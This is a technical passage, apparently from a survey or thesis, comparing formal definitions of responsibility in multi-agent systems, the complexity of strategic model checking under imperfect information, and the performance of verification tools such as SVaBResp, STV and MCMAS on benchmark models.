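In such cases, an investigator who defines responsibility by ability and one who defines it by the verdict can agree on every fact about what the agents did and could have done. The first asks whose restraint would have been enough to prevent the harm, and the second asks whose misconduct was enough to cause it. Their answers conflict only when someone attaches a consequence to the word "responsible", as a law does when it makes the responsible party pay.

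Some definitions compete because they are meant to answer the same question. For example, the three versions of Halpern and Pearl's definition are all meant to identify the causes of an event. The different accounts of seeing to it that something happens in a procedure with several steps also compete in this way.

### What a designer should check

The reversal in the table also appears in checks for voids. The pollution case has only one harmful combination of choices. It passes the check under the ability-based definition, because both factories are responsible, but fails under the seeing-to-it definition, because neither is.

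In the clemency case, three combinations of choices lead to an execution. All three are voids under the ability-based definition when the officials choose simultaneously. Under passive responsibility, the only void is the case where both officials refuse, because an official who refuses alone could have saved the prisoner. None of the three is a void under the "seeing to it" definition.

The Shapley value is a poor basis for this check. Baier, Funke and Majumdar note that their theory allows voids only in exceptional cases, such as when the agents could not have avoided the outcome even if they had all acted together, so almost every design would pass. The strategic version can also assign responsibility in surprising ways. If the board refuses and the governor supports clemency, each still has a share of 1/2, because only the two together could have guaranteed saving the prisoner. The causal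 version, which holds the other party's choice fixed, assigns all the responsibility to the board.

The reversal can also occur within one procedure. Under the two-person rule for launching missiles, the ability-based definition makes someone responsible for every launch but leaves every failure to launch a void. The seeing-to-it definition gives the opposite results. A launch is a void because nobody guarantees it alone. When there is no launch, Naumov and Tao note that a President who gave no order is responsible in this sense. An officer who refuses to turn a key also sees to it that no launch happens.

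One response is to count an agent as responsible if it has either kind of responsibility. This leaves no void in either of our cases, but Shi's guarantee for two agents who take turns does not extend to simultaneous choices. In matching pennies, neither player could have prevented a mismatch alone, and neither ensured it. Accepting either kind also makes no difference under Ramírez Abarca's stricter definition, because every actively responsible agent already counts as responsible on the grounds that it could have prevented the outcome.

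A designer should therefore choose the definition before running the check. The ability-based definition is the natural choice for ensuring that someone always has the power to stop a disaster, while the definition based on seeing to it is better for ensuring that nobody can settle a matter without being held responsible for it.

### Evidence from experiments and the law

An experiment could compare the definitions, because they predict different patterns of blame in the two cases. If people judge by ability, they should blame the polluters more than the officials, and if they judge by seeing to it, they should blame the officials more. The degree measure predicts that they will blame each polluter about twice as much as each official. A fair test would have to use the same story for both cases, since people may judge an execution more harshly than the killing of fish. For example, participants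 could read about two factories whose waste is deadly only when combined, or about two that each release deadly waste.

Gerstenberg and Lagnado's triangle-counting experiments tested a formal definition, Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, and favoured it over a simple "but for" test. The results support the idea that people consider how close an act was to being decisive, not only whether it was. But the experiments did not test "seeing to it" or the Shapley value, so they do not establish which of the main definitions fits best.

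Legal practice gives mixed support. Under the "but for" test, the classical test in criminal law, both factories caused the harm and neither official did. Künnemann and colleagues note that when this test fails, as in the puzzle of the poisoner and the shooter, lawyers can describe the harm more precisely as death by shooting, for which the shot was necessary.

The same method would also make the officials responsible. The board's refusal was necessary for "an execution that the board had refused to stop", and the governor's refusal was necessary for an execution that the governor had refused to stop. But a sufficiently detailed description can make almost any redundant act necessary, so a court needs another reason to prefer one description. That reason may well be that the act was sufficient for the harm.

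Courts also consider facts that most of these models leave out. Naumov and Tao point out in *Two Forms of Responsibility in Strategic Games* that the US Model Penal Code distinguishes harm done negligently, recklessly, knowingly and purposefully, as well as strict liability. A court might therefore convict one official and acquit the other for reasons unrelated to their power over the outcome.

The same paper discusses firing squads, which have the same structure as the clemency case. If several soldiers fire live rounds at once, none of them could have saved the prisoner alone, but each sees to his death. US military instructions from 1947 called for eight rifles, one to three of them loaded with blanks, to be placed at random in a rack. A soldier who pulls the trigger therefore doesn't know that the shot will guarantee the prisoner's death. The paper's definition requires this knowledge,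 so no soldier sees to the death under that definition.

The blanks would be pointless if soldiers judged themselves only by whether they could have prevented the death, because no soldier in a squad with eight live rifles could have prevented it anyway. The practice is therefore evidence that people care about having guaranteed a harm even when they could not have prevented it. The evidence is weak, because a soldier may simply take comfort in the chance that his own rifle held a blank.

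## How hidden information, memory and the form of the input change the cost

A checker usually has to work out what some agent or group could have done, whichever definition of responsibility it uses. How long this takes depends on what the agents see and remember, and on whether the input lists every possible step or gives a formula or program that generates them.

*Some Things are Easier for the Dumb and the Bright Ones* (Jamroga and Knapik) collects the known bounds for different kinds of information and memory. The table gives the complexity of checking a formula of alternating-time temporal logic on a model that lists every step.

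| What agents see | What they remember | Abilities of single agents | Abilities of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Makes no difference | P-complete | P-complete |
| Part of the state | Nothing | Δ2-complete | Δ2-complete |
| Part of the state | Everything | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |

### When one choice restricts another

With perfect information, the basic algorithm can pick an action for each state separately and never has to revise it, because an agent's choice in one state does not limit its choices in others. Memory makes no difference, because an action that is good in a given state is good however the system got there.

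Hidden information removes this independence. Suppose a technician faces an unlabelled control panel twice. He has to press the left button the first time and the right button the second time, and any mistake causes an explosion. The basic algorithm finds the correct button for each of the two states and returns that he can prevent the explosion. But the panel looks the same both times, so under a uniform memoryless strategy he presses the same button twice and causes an explosion.

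A program therefore has to search for a combination of choices that works everywhere. An agent that has two actions and can distinguish 40 situations has about a trillion strategies. As with ability-based responsibility, a single question about ability is then in NP, and nesting such questions in a formula raises the bound to Δ2.

Memory also affects who is responsible. Suppose the technician presses the right button first and causes the explosion. Under the definition of Yazdanpanah and colleagues, he is not responsible, because no memoryless strategy would have prevented it. If he can count to two, he had a strategy that would have prevented it, so he is responsible. A modeller can give him this memory without changing the definition, by letting him see whether he is pressing a button for the first or second time. But each further yes-or-no fact an agent must remember can double the number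 of states.

### Why perfect recall is too much for groups

A single agent with perfect recall can keep track of the set of states it might be in. Because the agent always knows this set, a program can treat each such set as a state in a new game with perfect information and run the basic algorithm on that game. This takes exponential time, since there may be exponentially many sets.

This method fails for two agents who see different things. The best action for one depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other has seen and what it expects the first to do. In general, no finite list of possibilities captures these dependencies.

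The proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* uses Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which read and write symbols on an endless tape. For any such machine, it constructs a small game between two teammates and an opponent:

1. The opponent secretly picks a cell of the tape or a separator between two neighbouring cells.
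2. At each step, the teammates have to act as the machine's program requires at that place. If the machine is reading the chosen cell and should move right, for example, agent 1 has to announce the move. A wrong action leads to an error state.
3. Agent 1 cannot tell this cell from the separator to its right, so it has to make the same announcement there. Agent 2 then has to repeat the announcement at the separator. It cannot tell the separator from the next cell, so it makes the announcement there too, and the machine's reading position moves one cell to the right.
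4. If the machine halts, no correct action remains. The teammates can therefore avoid the error for ever exactly when the machine never halts.

No program can decide whether an arbitrary machine halts, so no program can decide whether the teammates can avoid the error. The game has only a few states for each symbol and instruction of the machine, and each teammate sees only one yes-or-no signal.

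The same game shows that joint responsibility is undecidable if strategies may use perfect recall. Either teammate can cause the error at the first step by acting out of turn, so neither could have prevented it alone. If one does, the pair is responsible for the error exactly when the machine never halts.

### Restrictions that restore decidability

The simplest remedy is to limit memory in advance. Vester (2013), in *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies*, proves that the problem is then Δ2-complete again, as it is without memory. If memory must be finite but has no fixed limit, the problem is still undecidable for three or more players. A program can try memories of size one, two, three and so on, and it will eventually find a working strategy if there is one, but otherwise the search never ends.

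Limiting the length of the run also works, because a finite game tree has only finitely many strategies. The members of a group can also pool what they see, as in Dima, Enea and Guelev's *Model-Checking an Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge, Imperfect Information, Perfect Recall*. The group then acts like one better-informed agent. But this can make people responsible for failing to use information they never had. For example, two officials who each know half of a code would be jointly responsible for not entering it, even if they had no way to contact each other.

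Other restrictions limit how information differs between agents. The problem is decidable if the agents form a hierarchy in which each sees everything that the next one sees, because the chain of guesses then ends at the best-informed agent. It is also decidable if all actions are public. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) prove further decidability results for agents with perfect recall. Ferrando and Malvone (2023), in *Towards the Verification of Strategic Properties in Multi-Agent Systems with Imperfect Information*, look for parts of a model in which verification is decidable and combine the results. Any answer their method gives is correct, but no such method can always give one.

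Jamroga and Knapik examined whether checking is easier when agents distinguish states very well or very poorly. In the table, an agent has *good sight* if it confuses each state with at most a fixed number of others, and *poor sight* if it can distinguish only a fixed number of situations (at least two).

| Who | Memory | Good sight | Poor sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agents | none | Δ2-complete | P-complete |
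| Single agents | perfect | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Groups | none | Δ2-complete | Δ2-complete, or P-complete if the number of agents is fixed |
| Groups | perfect | left open | undecidable |

A sensor that reads one of three values and has four possible actions has only 64 memoryless strategies, so a program can try them all. A controller with perfect recall has few possibilities to track if it loses sight of only a few robots at a time. Neither restriction helps in the other case. Without memory, the problem is as hard as the general case even if each state looks like at most one other, because chains of such pairs can force an agent to make the same choice in many states.

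An agent that remembers everything but sees nothing can only count steps. Checking this case is easier than checking one where the agent sees only part of what happens, and it takes polynomial space, even for groups of agents.

### Two cheap bounds

Approximation is an alternative to restricting the model. Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski (2016), in *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information*, replace the exact question about ability with two easier ones:

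- **Upper bound:** could the group secure the goal if it had perfect information? If not, it cannot do so with less.
- **Lower bound:** can a program build a uniform strategy piece by piece, without ever revising a choice? If so, the group has the ability.

If the upper and lower bounds give the same answer, that is the answer to the exact question. If the upper bound gives "yes" and the lower bound gives "no", the question remains open.

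For the goal of preventing harm, the lower bound works as follows:

1. Sort the states into blocks. Two states belong to the same block if a chain of states connects them and, at each link, some member of the group cannot tell the two states apart.
2. Discard every block that contains a harmful state.
3. Discard every block for which no uniform plan works from all its states at once, where a plan works if the next state is always in one of the remaining blocks.
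4. Repeat step 3 until nothing changes. From any remaining state, the group can prevent the harm for ever.

The plans for different blocks never conflict, because states that look alike to a member are always in the same block. These steps follow the proof in the paper. The printed definition also allows a path of zero steps, so every group would count as able to prevent any harm that it knows has not yet happened.

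For a single agent, computing both bounds takes time proportional to the number of transitions times the length of the formula. For groups, finding a plan for a block can be NP-hard, so the method works best when the members have similar information and the blocks are small.

Jamroga and colleagues tested the bounds on the last tricks of bridge games, where the declarer must plan without seeing the opponents' hands. The bounds agreed on every deal tested with decks of up to 20 cards, while exact checking was feasible only for the very smallest decks. With an absent-minded declarer, who noticed the cards on the table only at the end of each trick, the bounds agreed on all deals with four cards, 90% with eight and 80% with twelve. A full deck has 52 cards, and Jamroga and colleagues found that the gap between the bounds grows in decks of more than 20.

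### Responsibility needs both bounds

Under the ability-based definition, a group is responsible if it could have prevented the outcome and no smaller part of it could. To confirm this, a checker needs the lower bound to show that the group could have prevented the outcome and the upper bound to show that no smaller part could. It can clear the group if either the upper bound shows that the group could not have prevented the outcome or the lower bound shows that a smaller part could.

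The table applies both bounds to the poisoned cup, where WS, NS, ES and NEW are the responsible groups.

| Groups | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| N, E, W, S, NE, NW, EW | not responsible | could not have saved the king even with perfect information |
| WS | responsible | the lower bound confirms its power, and the upper bound rules out W and S alone |
| NWS, EWS, NEWS | not responsible | WS could have saved the king without the others |
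| NS, ES, NEW, NES | open | the two bounds disagree |

S does not know what is in the cup, so all four possible contents belong to one block. W and S have a joint plan that works for the whole block, in which W adds his pill and S keeps his. N and S could also have saved the king by both keeping their pills, but the lower bound does not count this plan because the block includes a cup with 4 grams of poison, from which S could not have saved the king without W's help. That cup is impossible if N keeps his pill, but the method does not account for what agents can infer from their own plan.

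The bounds therefore settle eleven of the fifteen groups, so only the other four need an exact search. Jamroga and colleagues found the same weakness in two standard benchmarks, where the agents forget their own earlier actions. They consider such forgetfulness unrealistic. S, by contrast, has forgotten nothing but never saw what N did, so he can only infer it from their joint plan.

The upper bound also needs an adjustment for the definition of Yazdanpanah and colleagues, which counts lucky guesses, as in the example of the safe. Jamroga and colleagues require a strategy to work from every state that the members consider possible. The lower bound is valid for both definitions, but for the first definition the checker has to compute the upper bound from the actual state alone. Otherwise it could clear a group of responsibility when the group might have guessed correctly.

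### Tables, formulas and programs

Suppose 30 sensors can each signal or stay silent, and an alarm sounds if at least ten signal. A table of every combination has 2^30 rows, or over a billion, for a single state, while a short formula can express the same rule.

The next table shows how the form of the input affects the complexity of checking a formula of alternating-time temporal logic when the agents have perfect information and their number can vary. The middle column covers the algorithm's basic step, which is to decide whether a given group of agents can force the next state to be in a given set.

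| Form of the input | Basic step | Whole formula |
|---|---|---|
| All states and all combinations of actions | a simple lookup | P-complete |
| All states, with each action given as the set of next states it allows | NP-complete | Δ2-complete |
| All states, with formulas for the transitions | Σ2-complete | Δ3-complete |
| A program that generates the states | not a separate step | EXPTIME-complete |

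Laroussinie and colleagues proved the Δ2 and Δ3 results. In the second row, each agent's action rules out some next states, and exactly one state remains after everyone has chosen. A program can guess the group's actions and quickly check which states they still allow. With transition formulas, it has to guess the group's actions and then show that no combination of the others' actions leads outside the target set. This "exists, then for all" question is in Σ2. Checking the whole formula takes a series of such questions, and Δ3 is the class of problems a quick program can solve with a series of Σ2 questions.

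Jamroga and Dix incorrectly claimed that the problem is Σ2-complete when transitions are given as formulas. Laroussinie and colleagues traced the error to negation. Even when a group cannot force a goal, the other agents may be unable to prevent it, as in matching pennies. Negation matters for responsibility because it is needed to show that no smaller group had the power to prevent an outcome.

The last row comes from *On the Complexity of Practical ATL Model Checking*, by van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge. In their models, each agent is a small program that controls some variables. Thirty on/off variables produce over a billion states, so even the list of states is too long to write out. A game on such a model can last exponentially many steps.

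When formulas describe the transitions, checking memoryless agents stays within Δ3 even when information is hidden from them. Even without hidden information, the checker has to guess the group's actions and consider every response. With hidden information, it can instead guess a complete uniform strategy, which contains only one action per agent for each listed state, and then consider every response to that strategy. The undecidability proof for perfect recall uses a fully listed model, so listing the model in full does not make that problem decidable.

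### Is a polynomial bound reassuring?

A polynomial bound for fully listed models is reassuring when there are few agents. Three public bodies with five options each have only 125 combinations of actions, so the full table is easy to write out. With a fixed number of agents, the table grows only polynomially as they get more options. With many agents, the table can be exponentially larger than the rules it came from, and it must be built before the polynomial algorithm can run. *Easy Yet Hard* warns that complexity results are often far from the computing resources needed in practice, and that the same problem can have different results in different contexts.

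In *Approximate Verification of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information Using Local Models*, Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Kim (2025) compute a lower bound on a voter's strategic ability, using a small model that contains only that voter's view of the election. With eight voters, the check took less than a hundredth of a second, but building the small model took over an hour. The method covers only single agents and goals that the agent can observe. Because it has no upper bound, it can confirm that a voter had the power to prevent an outcome but cannot show that the voter lacked that power.

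Building the model is not always slow. In a version of the election where people could vote again, Kurpiewski and colleagues built the small model for 50 voters in under a minute, using the fact that the voters were alike and did not interact directly. *Concurrent Game Structures with Roles* (Pedersen, Dyrkolbotn and colleagues, 2013) uses a similar idea to shrink the table. If agents in the same role are interchangeable, the table needs to record only how many of them choose each action, so it shrinks unless every agent has its own role. The alarm with 30 identical sensors then has 31 cases instead of a billion, and with two types of sensor and fifteen of each, it has 256.

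Any ten sensors have the same power, so responsibility checks can use this symmetry to calculate what groups can do. But identifying which sensors failed still requires a record of what each one did.

Hardness results depend less on the form of the input than polynomial algorithms do. Any table can be rewritten as a formula or program of similar size, so a problem that is hard for fully listed models is at least as hard for compact ones. For example, Mascle and colleagues proved that deciding whether an agent has a positive Shapley share is NP-hard for listed transition systems, so it is also NP-hard when a program generates the system. An algorithm that is polynomial for listed models may no longer be polynomial for compact ones, as the tests for responsibility voids showed.

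## What the tools can check, and at what size

SVaBResp, a program developed mainly at the Technical University of Dresden, computes Shapley shares, which measure how much responsibility each part of a system bears for an observed failure. Baier and colleagues describe its current version, which combines three earlier prototypes. The tests for excuses and for voids have no tool of their own.

The user writes the system in the language of PRISM, a widely used model checker. Each component is a module with variables and rules, such as "if x is below 5, x may increase by 1". PRISM models can contain probabilities, but SVaBResp accepts only models without them. It then works in four stages:

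1. Build the transition system.
2. Prune the states that cannot be responsible. These include states with a single exit, states from which the goal is certain even if the coalition controls nothing, and states from which it is out of reach even if the coalition controls everything.
3. Group the remaining states into larger agents, if the user asks for this.
4. Compute the shares, either by trying every coalition or by first narrowing down the agents that matter.

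Each additional agent doubles the number of coalitions, so trying every coalition quickly becomes impractical. Checking a model of a railway station with 84 states and 27 agents took 26 seconds. If the time doubles with each added agent, 53 agents would take more than 50 years, even in an equally small model. Baier and colleagues put the practical limit at about 30 agents.

The prototype in *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* can get around this limit by estimating the shares from randomly chosen coalitions. An estimate from 10,000 random joining orders would have a standard error of at most half a percentage point, which is good enough to rank the agents with the largest shares. But sampling can't show that an agent's share is zero, because an agent with a share of one in a million would probably never make the difference in the sample.

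### Grouping states into agents

*Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* describes three automatic ways to form larger agents:

- **By module.** Each component of the program becomes an agent.
- **By the value of a variable.** In a model of a drive from Malmö to Västerås, grouping the states by the hour gives positive shares only to 8, 9, 10 and 13 o'clock. The navigator can sleep at other times.
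- **By action.** Each named action becomes an agent, which decides whether that action is available.

With seven agents, the computing time grew in proportion to the number of states, which went up to 500,000. Transferring the largest model from PRISM to the prototype took four minutes, but the current version of SVaBResp builds the model itself.

Grouping by module is harder when several modules can move in the same state, because no single module owns that state. The tool therefore adds a scheduler that first picks which module moves, but the scheduler can receive responsibility that seems to belong elsewhere. In the first model of the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle about people competing for shared forks, the scheduler had a share of 1 because it picked the joint action "philosopher 1 takes fork 2", which left the philosopher nothing to decide. In a second version, each philosopher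 first chooses a fork and then takes it, which reduced the scheduler's share to 1/2. A similar change to a model of three generals reduced its share from 1 to 0.08. A large share for the scheduler is a reason to check how the model represents choices before drawing conclusions about the system.

Grouping by value can mislead in a similar way. In a protocol that sends a message in pieces over an unreliable channel, the first piece repeatedly failed to arrive. When the analysts grouped states by the sender's position in its program, "waiting for an acknowledgement" got 2/3 of the responsibility, although the sender makes no choice there. When they grouped states by the positions of both the sender and the channel, all the responsibility fell on states where the channel begins a transmission, which is where it can lose a piece.

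### Splitting only the blocks that matter

Grouping by hand requires a guess about which parts belong together. The refinement algorithm of Baier and colleagues finds the responsible agents without such a guess:

1. Put all the agents into one block, or into a few.
2. Find every block that makes a difference, meaning that some coalition of other blocks cannot secure the goal until this block joins.
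3. If all these blocks contain a single agent, stop. They are the responsible agents.
4. Otherwise, split one of the larger blocks that make a difference, and return to step 2.

It is safe to stop at step 3 because the algorithm cannot have missed a responsible agent. If it had missed an agent *a*, some coalition C would fail without *a* but succeed with it. If we enlarged C and *a* together to whole blocks, the result would still succeed. It would also succeed after we removed every block that makes no difference, including the one that contains *a*. Only single agents that were already in C would then remain, so C would succeed without *a*, which is a contradiction.

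The speed depends on how the algorithm splits a block. Suppose block B enables coalition C to secure the goal. The algorithm finds the region of states from which C can secure the goal with B's help but not without it. The *frontier* consists of the members of B in this region that have a step leading out of it. The algorithm splits off one member of the frontier.

Baier and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a system that has ten ordinary states, s0 to s9, and a bad state that it must never enter. Each state is an agent, and the program always splits off the frontier state with the lowest number.

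| Round | Already split off | Does the large block make a difference? | Frontier | Split off next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | yes, by itself | s3, s6, s8 | s3 |
| 2 | s3 | yes, by itself | s6, s8 | s6 |
| 3 | s3, s6 | yes, by itself | s2 | s2 |
| 4 | s2, s3, s6 | yes, together with s6 | s8 | s8 |
| 5 | s2, s3, s6, s8 | no | none | stop |

In round 3, s6 makes no difference, because the large block can keep the system safe without it and s6 can do nothing alone. It starts to matter in round 4, after s2 has left the large block, so the program can't discard a block just because it is powerless in one round. (The printed walkthrough lists s6 as relevant one round too early, but this does not affect the result.)

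Only four states remain, so the program has to consider 16 coalitions, compared with 2,048 if it treated all eleven states as separate agents. States s2 and s3 can each keep the system safe alone, while s6 and s8 can do so only together. If the four join in random order, s6 is decisive only when s8 comes first and s6 second, which has probability 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12. The share of s6 is therefore 1/12, and by symmetry so is that of s8. States s2 and s3 split the rest equally, with 5/12 each.

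### Measurements and failures

Baier and colleagues tested nine models on a laptop, with a 60-second limit. The table counts agents after pruning and grouping. The refinement times are for runs that started with a single block and picked a random state from the frontier.

| Model | States | Agents | Responsible agents | Every coalition | With refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining philosophers | 36 | 22 | 22 | 0.7 s | 0.9 s |
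| Railway station | 84 | 27 | 24 | 26 s | 7.7 s |
| Generals | 60 | 38 | 20 | timed out | 1.0 s |
| Medical lab | 1,715,201 | 53 | 2 | timed out | 23 s |
| Clouds | 999,002 | 332,999 | 1 | timed out | 1.7 s |
| Complex clouds | 999,999 | 857,136 | 4 | timed out | 3.0 s |
| Large frontier, two versions | 41 | 39 | 21 | timed out | timed out |
| Almost empty frontier | 101 | 100 | 1 | timed out | timed out |

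In the philosopher model, every state that survives pruning is responsible, so refinement can't eliminate any and only adds a little time. In the two cloud models, only a handful of almost a million states are critical, and refinement finds them within seconds.

The last two rows are stress tests designed to have large frontiers. For safety and reachability goals, Baier and colleagues prove that the frontier always contains at least one responsible state, which is weaker than their claim that the frontier rule is optimal. The frontier may also contain many states that are not responsible, and each time the program picks one of these, it creates another useless block and doubles the number of coalitions. For Büchi goals, the frontier can be empty, and the program then has to pick a state from the whole region.

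A different setting solved each of the stress tests almost instantly. For each version of the large frontier, exactly one of the four frontier rules finished, a different one each time, and it took under 0.3 seconds. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which rule solved which version. For the almost empty frontier, runs starting with one, two or three blocks timed out, while starting with four took 66 milliseconds and starting with five took 13. But starting with five blocks made the generals model five times slower. Since nobody knows the best setting in advance, a user could run several in parallel and stop when the first one finishes.

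When the program ignored the frontier and split off a random state from the region instead, it timed out on all nine models, including the dining philosophers model, which needs no refinement.

### Finding a faulty centrifuge

The medical lab example shows what grouping and refinement can do together. Ten centrifuges test samples for an infection. An infected sample soaks through 2 or 3 centimetres of a test strip per minute, and a clean one through 0 or 1. After three minutes, the centrifuge reports an infection if the sample has soaked through at least 4 centimetres. A working centrifuge is always right, because by then an infected sample has soaked through at least 6 centimetres and a clean one at most 3.

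A model checker found that the lab could report too many clean samples. The code has hundreds of lines, so finding the reason by hand would be slow. Treating each module and each shared action as an agent gives 53 agents, which is still too many to try every coalition. With refinement, SVaBResp took less than 30 seconds and assigned half the responsibility to Centrifuge 5 and half to the scheduler.

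The error was in the code of Centrifuge 5, which tested whether the time was *at most* three minutes instead of *exactly* three, so the centrifuge could stop early. After one minute, an infected sample has travelled only 2 or 3 centimetres and looks clean. The scheduler is partly responsible because it could have kept samples away from that centrifuge.

The shares pointed the engineer to two of 53 places, but they did not identify the bug or distinguish a defective component from one that could have worked around the defect. Two equal shares are also ambiguous, as with the two factories and the two clemency officials.

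### Asking a general checker about responsibility

SVaBResp computes shares of responsibility, but it does not report which coalitions are responsible under the ability-based definition or whether a design has responsibility voids. *E-voting, Card Games, and Drone Teams* (Kurpiewski 2025) surveys nine verification tools, none of which has a built-in query for either question. The closest is Tamarin, which can check verdicts about sets of parties in security protocols once someone has generated the right lemmas.

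A user can still answer these questions with a general checker of strategic ability by splitting them into several queries, as in the procedure for the 2019 definition of Yazdanpanah and colleagues. For the two officers who fail to launch a missile, this takes three queries, one about the pair and one about each officer. For a longer history, a script would repeat such queries at every state. Kurpiewski's checker, STV (StraTegic Verifier), can cover the whole history with one run per group, because its approximation algorithms label all the states from which the group has the ability.

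The script also has to make the checker use the 2019 definition's notion of ability, because lucky guesses count as ability under that definition but not, by default, in STV. Kurpiewski describes a simple way to do this, which is to add a new starting state whose only step leads to the actual starting state, so that the group knows where it is at the start.

With perfect information, a single formula of alternating-time temporal logic would be enough to check for voids. Let h be the harm and U mean "until":

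⟨⟨everyone⟩⟩ ((¬⟨⟨1⟩⟩□¬h ∧ … ∧ ¬⟨⟨n⟩⟩□¬h) U h)

The formula is true if some path leads to the harm and no single agent could have prevented the harm at any point on that path. In the clemency procedure, with a deserving prisoner, it is true because of the step from *board* to *prison*. This encoding is a suggestion, not a reported experiment, but MCMAS, one of the best-known checkers for multi-agent systems, already accepts formulas of this logic.

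The factory experiments in Kurpiewski's thesis come closest to a responsibility query. Robots carry parts between machines, and the experiments test how many robots an attacker must control to stop production. With two robots, one was enough. With three, the attacker needed two, or only one if the robots ran on batteries and used charging stations. The smallest groups that can stop production are the ones forward responsible for the stoppage, as Baier, Funke and Majumdar define the term. If we replace the stoppage with a harmful outcome, the same search finds the size of the smallest groups responsible for the harm, but an investigator would also want to know which robots are in them.

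### How large a system can these checkers handle?

MCMAS stores sets of states in a compressed form called a decision diagram, so it can handle some very large models. It is meant mainly for systems with perfect information and is slow when agents see only part of the state. STV has faster methods for that case, including the upper and lower bounds on ability. It also has an exact search, DominoDFS, which builds a strategy step by step and discards partial strategies that are worse than others.

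The table shows the largest models that STV settled and how far MCMAS got on the same benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Whose ability | STV | MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of a bridge game | the declarer | 70,094,091 states in 75 minutes | 346 states in 2.4 hours; timed out at 12,953 |
| Castles, a war game | workers from two castles | five workers in 45 minutes | three workers in 3.6 hours |
| Selene, a voting protocol | a coercer | 596,577 states in about a minute | 16,777 states in 4 minutes; timed out at 22,365 |
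| Agents that learn from one another | an intruder | 93,581,930 states in about 9 hours | not reported |

Kurpiewski developed STV and ran the comparison himself, using MCMAS for a task it was not mainly designed for. The thesis dates from December 2025, but its experiments come from papers published between 2019 and 2023. The largest bridge result is for one hand-picked deal, and STV ran out of memory on random deals of the same size.

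Even the systems with many states have few agents. The Selene model with almost 600,000 states has two voters and two candidates, and STV ran out of memory with four voters and two candidates. The largest learning system has five agents, and building the model for six took more than eight hours. Adding batteries to the robots in the factory multiplied the number of states by eight.

A fast answer may also be inconclusive. Kurpiewski tested four versions of the question whether a coercer can detect disobedient voters in Selene, each on seven configurations that fitted in memory. The upper and lower bounds agreed in 10 of the 28 cases. For the learning system, the bounds agreed every time, showing that an intruder can always keep at least one agent from learning well but cannot do this to all of them.

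Checking responsibility multiplies these running times because it requires several queries. In the castles game, one query about five workers took 45 minutes. Testing whether those five are a responsible group also requires a query for each of the five sets of four. If those queries take equally long, the check takes four and a half hours for each state of the history. Queries with a negative answer may take even longer, because the search can stop at the first successful strategy but must rule out every candidate to show that none exists.

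### Choosing strategies with responsibility in mind

Model checking can also help agents decide what to do. In *Responsibility-Aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (AAAI 2025), Mu, Najib and Oren look for a Nash equilibrium among agents who care about both their reward and their expected share of causal responsibility. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy.

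The search for probabilities that leave no agent with a reason to change can be reduced to *parametric* model checking, in which some probabilities in the model are unknowns. The checker then returns a formula instead of a number. For example, suppose factory A pollutes with probability p and factory B independently with probability q, and the fish die only if both pollute. The formula for the probability that the fish die is then pq. A program can use such formulas to work out which values of p and q leave neither factory with a reason to change. The formulas can become very large when there are many unknowns, so the method is best suited to small games.

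### Do worst-case bounds predict running times?

The complexity bounds predict running times poorly when applied to the size of the input. SVaBResp handled 857,136 agents in three seconds but timed out with 39. The number of responsible agents is a better guide. Once refinement has found these agents, the tool tries every coalition of them to compute their shares, so the running time grows exponentially with their number. At the speed measured for the railway station, a system with 40 responsible agents would take about two and a half days. The user doesn't know how many agents are responsible until refinement has finished.

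Checkers of strategic ability show a similar pattern. STV settled a bridge game with 70 million states, but on random models with 1,000 states its bounds never matched, and DominoDFS reached its 90-second limit. Another of Kurpiewski's methods starts with a strategy for perfect information and tries to change it so that it chooses the same action in states the agent cannot tell apart. On these random models, it always succeeded when the sets of indistinguishable states were small, and in 10% of cases when they were large. The theory does not predict this difference, because Jamroga and Knapik proved that for agents without memory the problem remains Δ2-complete even if each state looks like at most one other.

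A favourable benchmark is therefore weak evidence about a new system, and few of the benchmarks resemble systems in use. The models for SVaBResp are mostly textbook puzzles, stress tests and small illustrations. Kurpiewski's include card games, a war game and random graphs, as well as simplified factories, drones and elections. Selene is a serious proposal for real elections, but its model has at most four voters. The clearest examples from deployed systems are the security protocols checked with Tamarin, such as certificate transparency. Protocol designers have already written down what each party may do, but anyone checking a hospital, a ministry or a team of software agents must first write that description.
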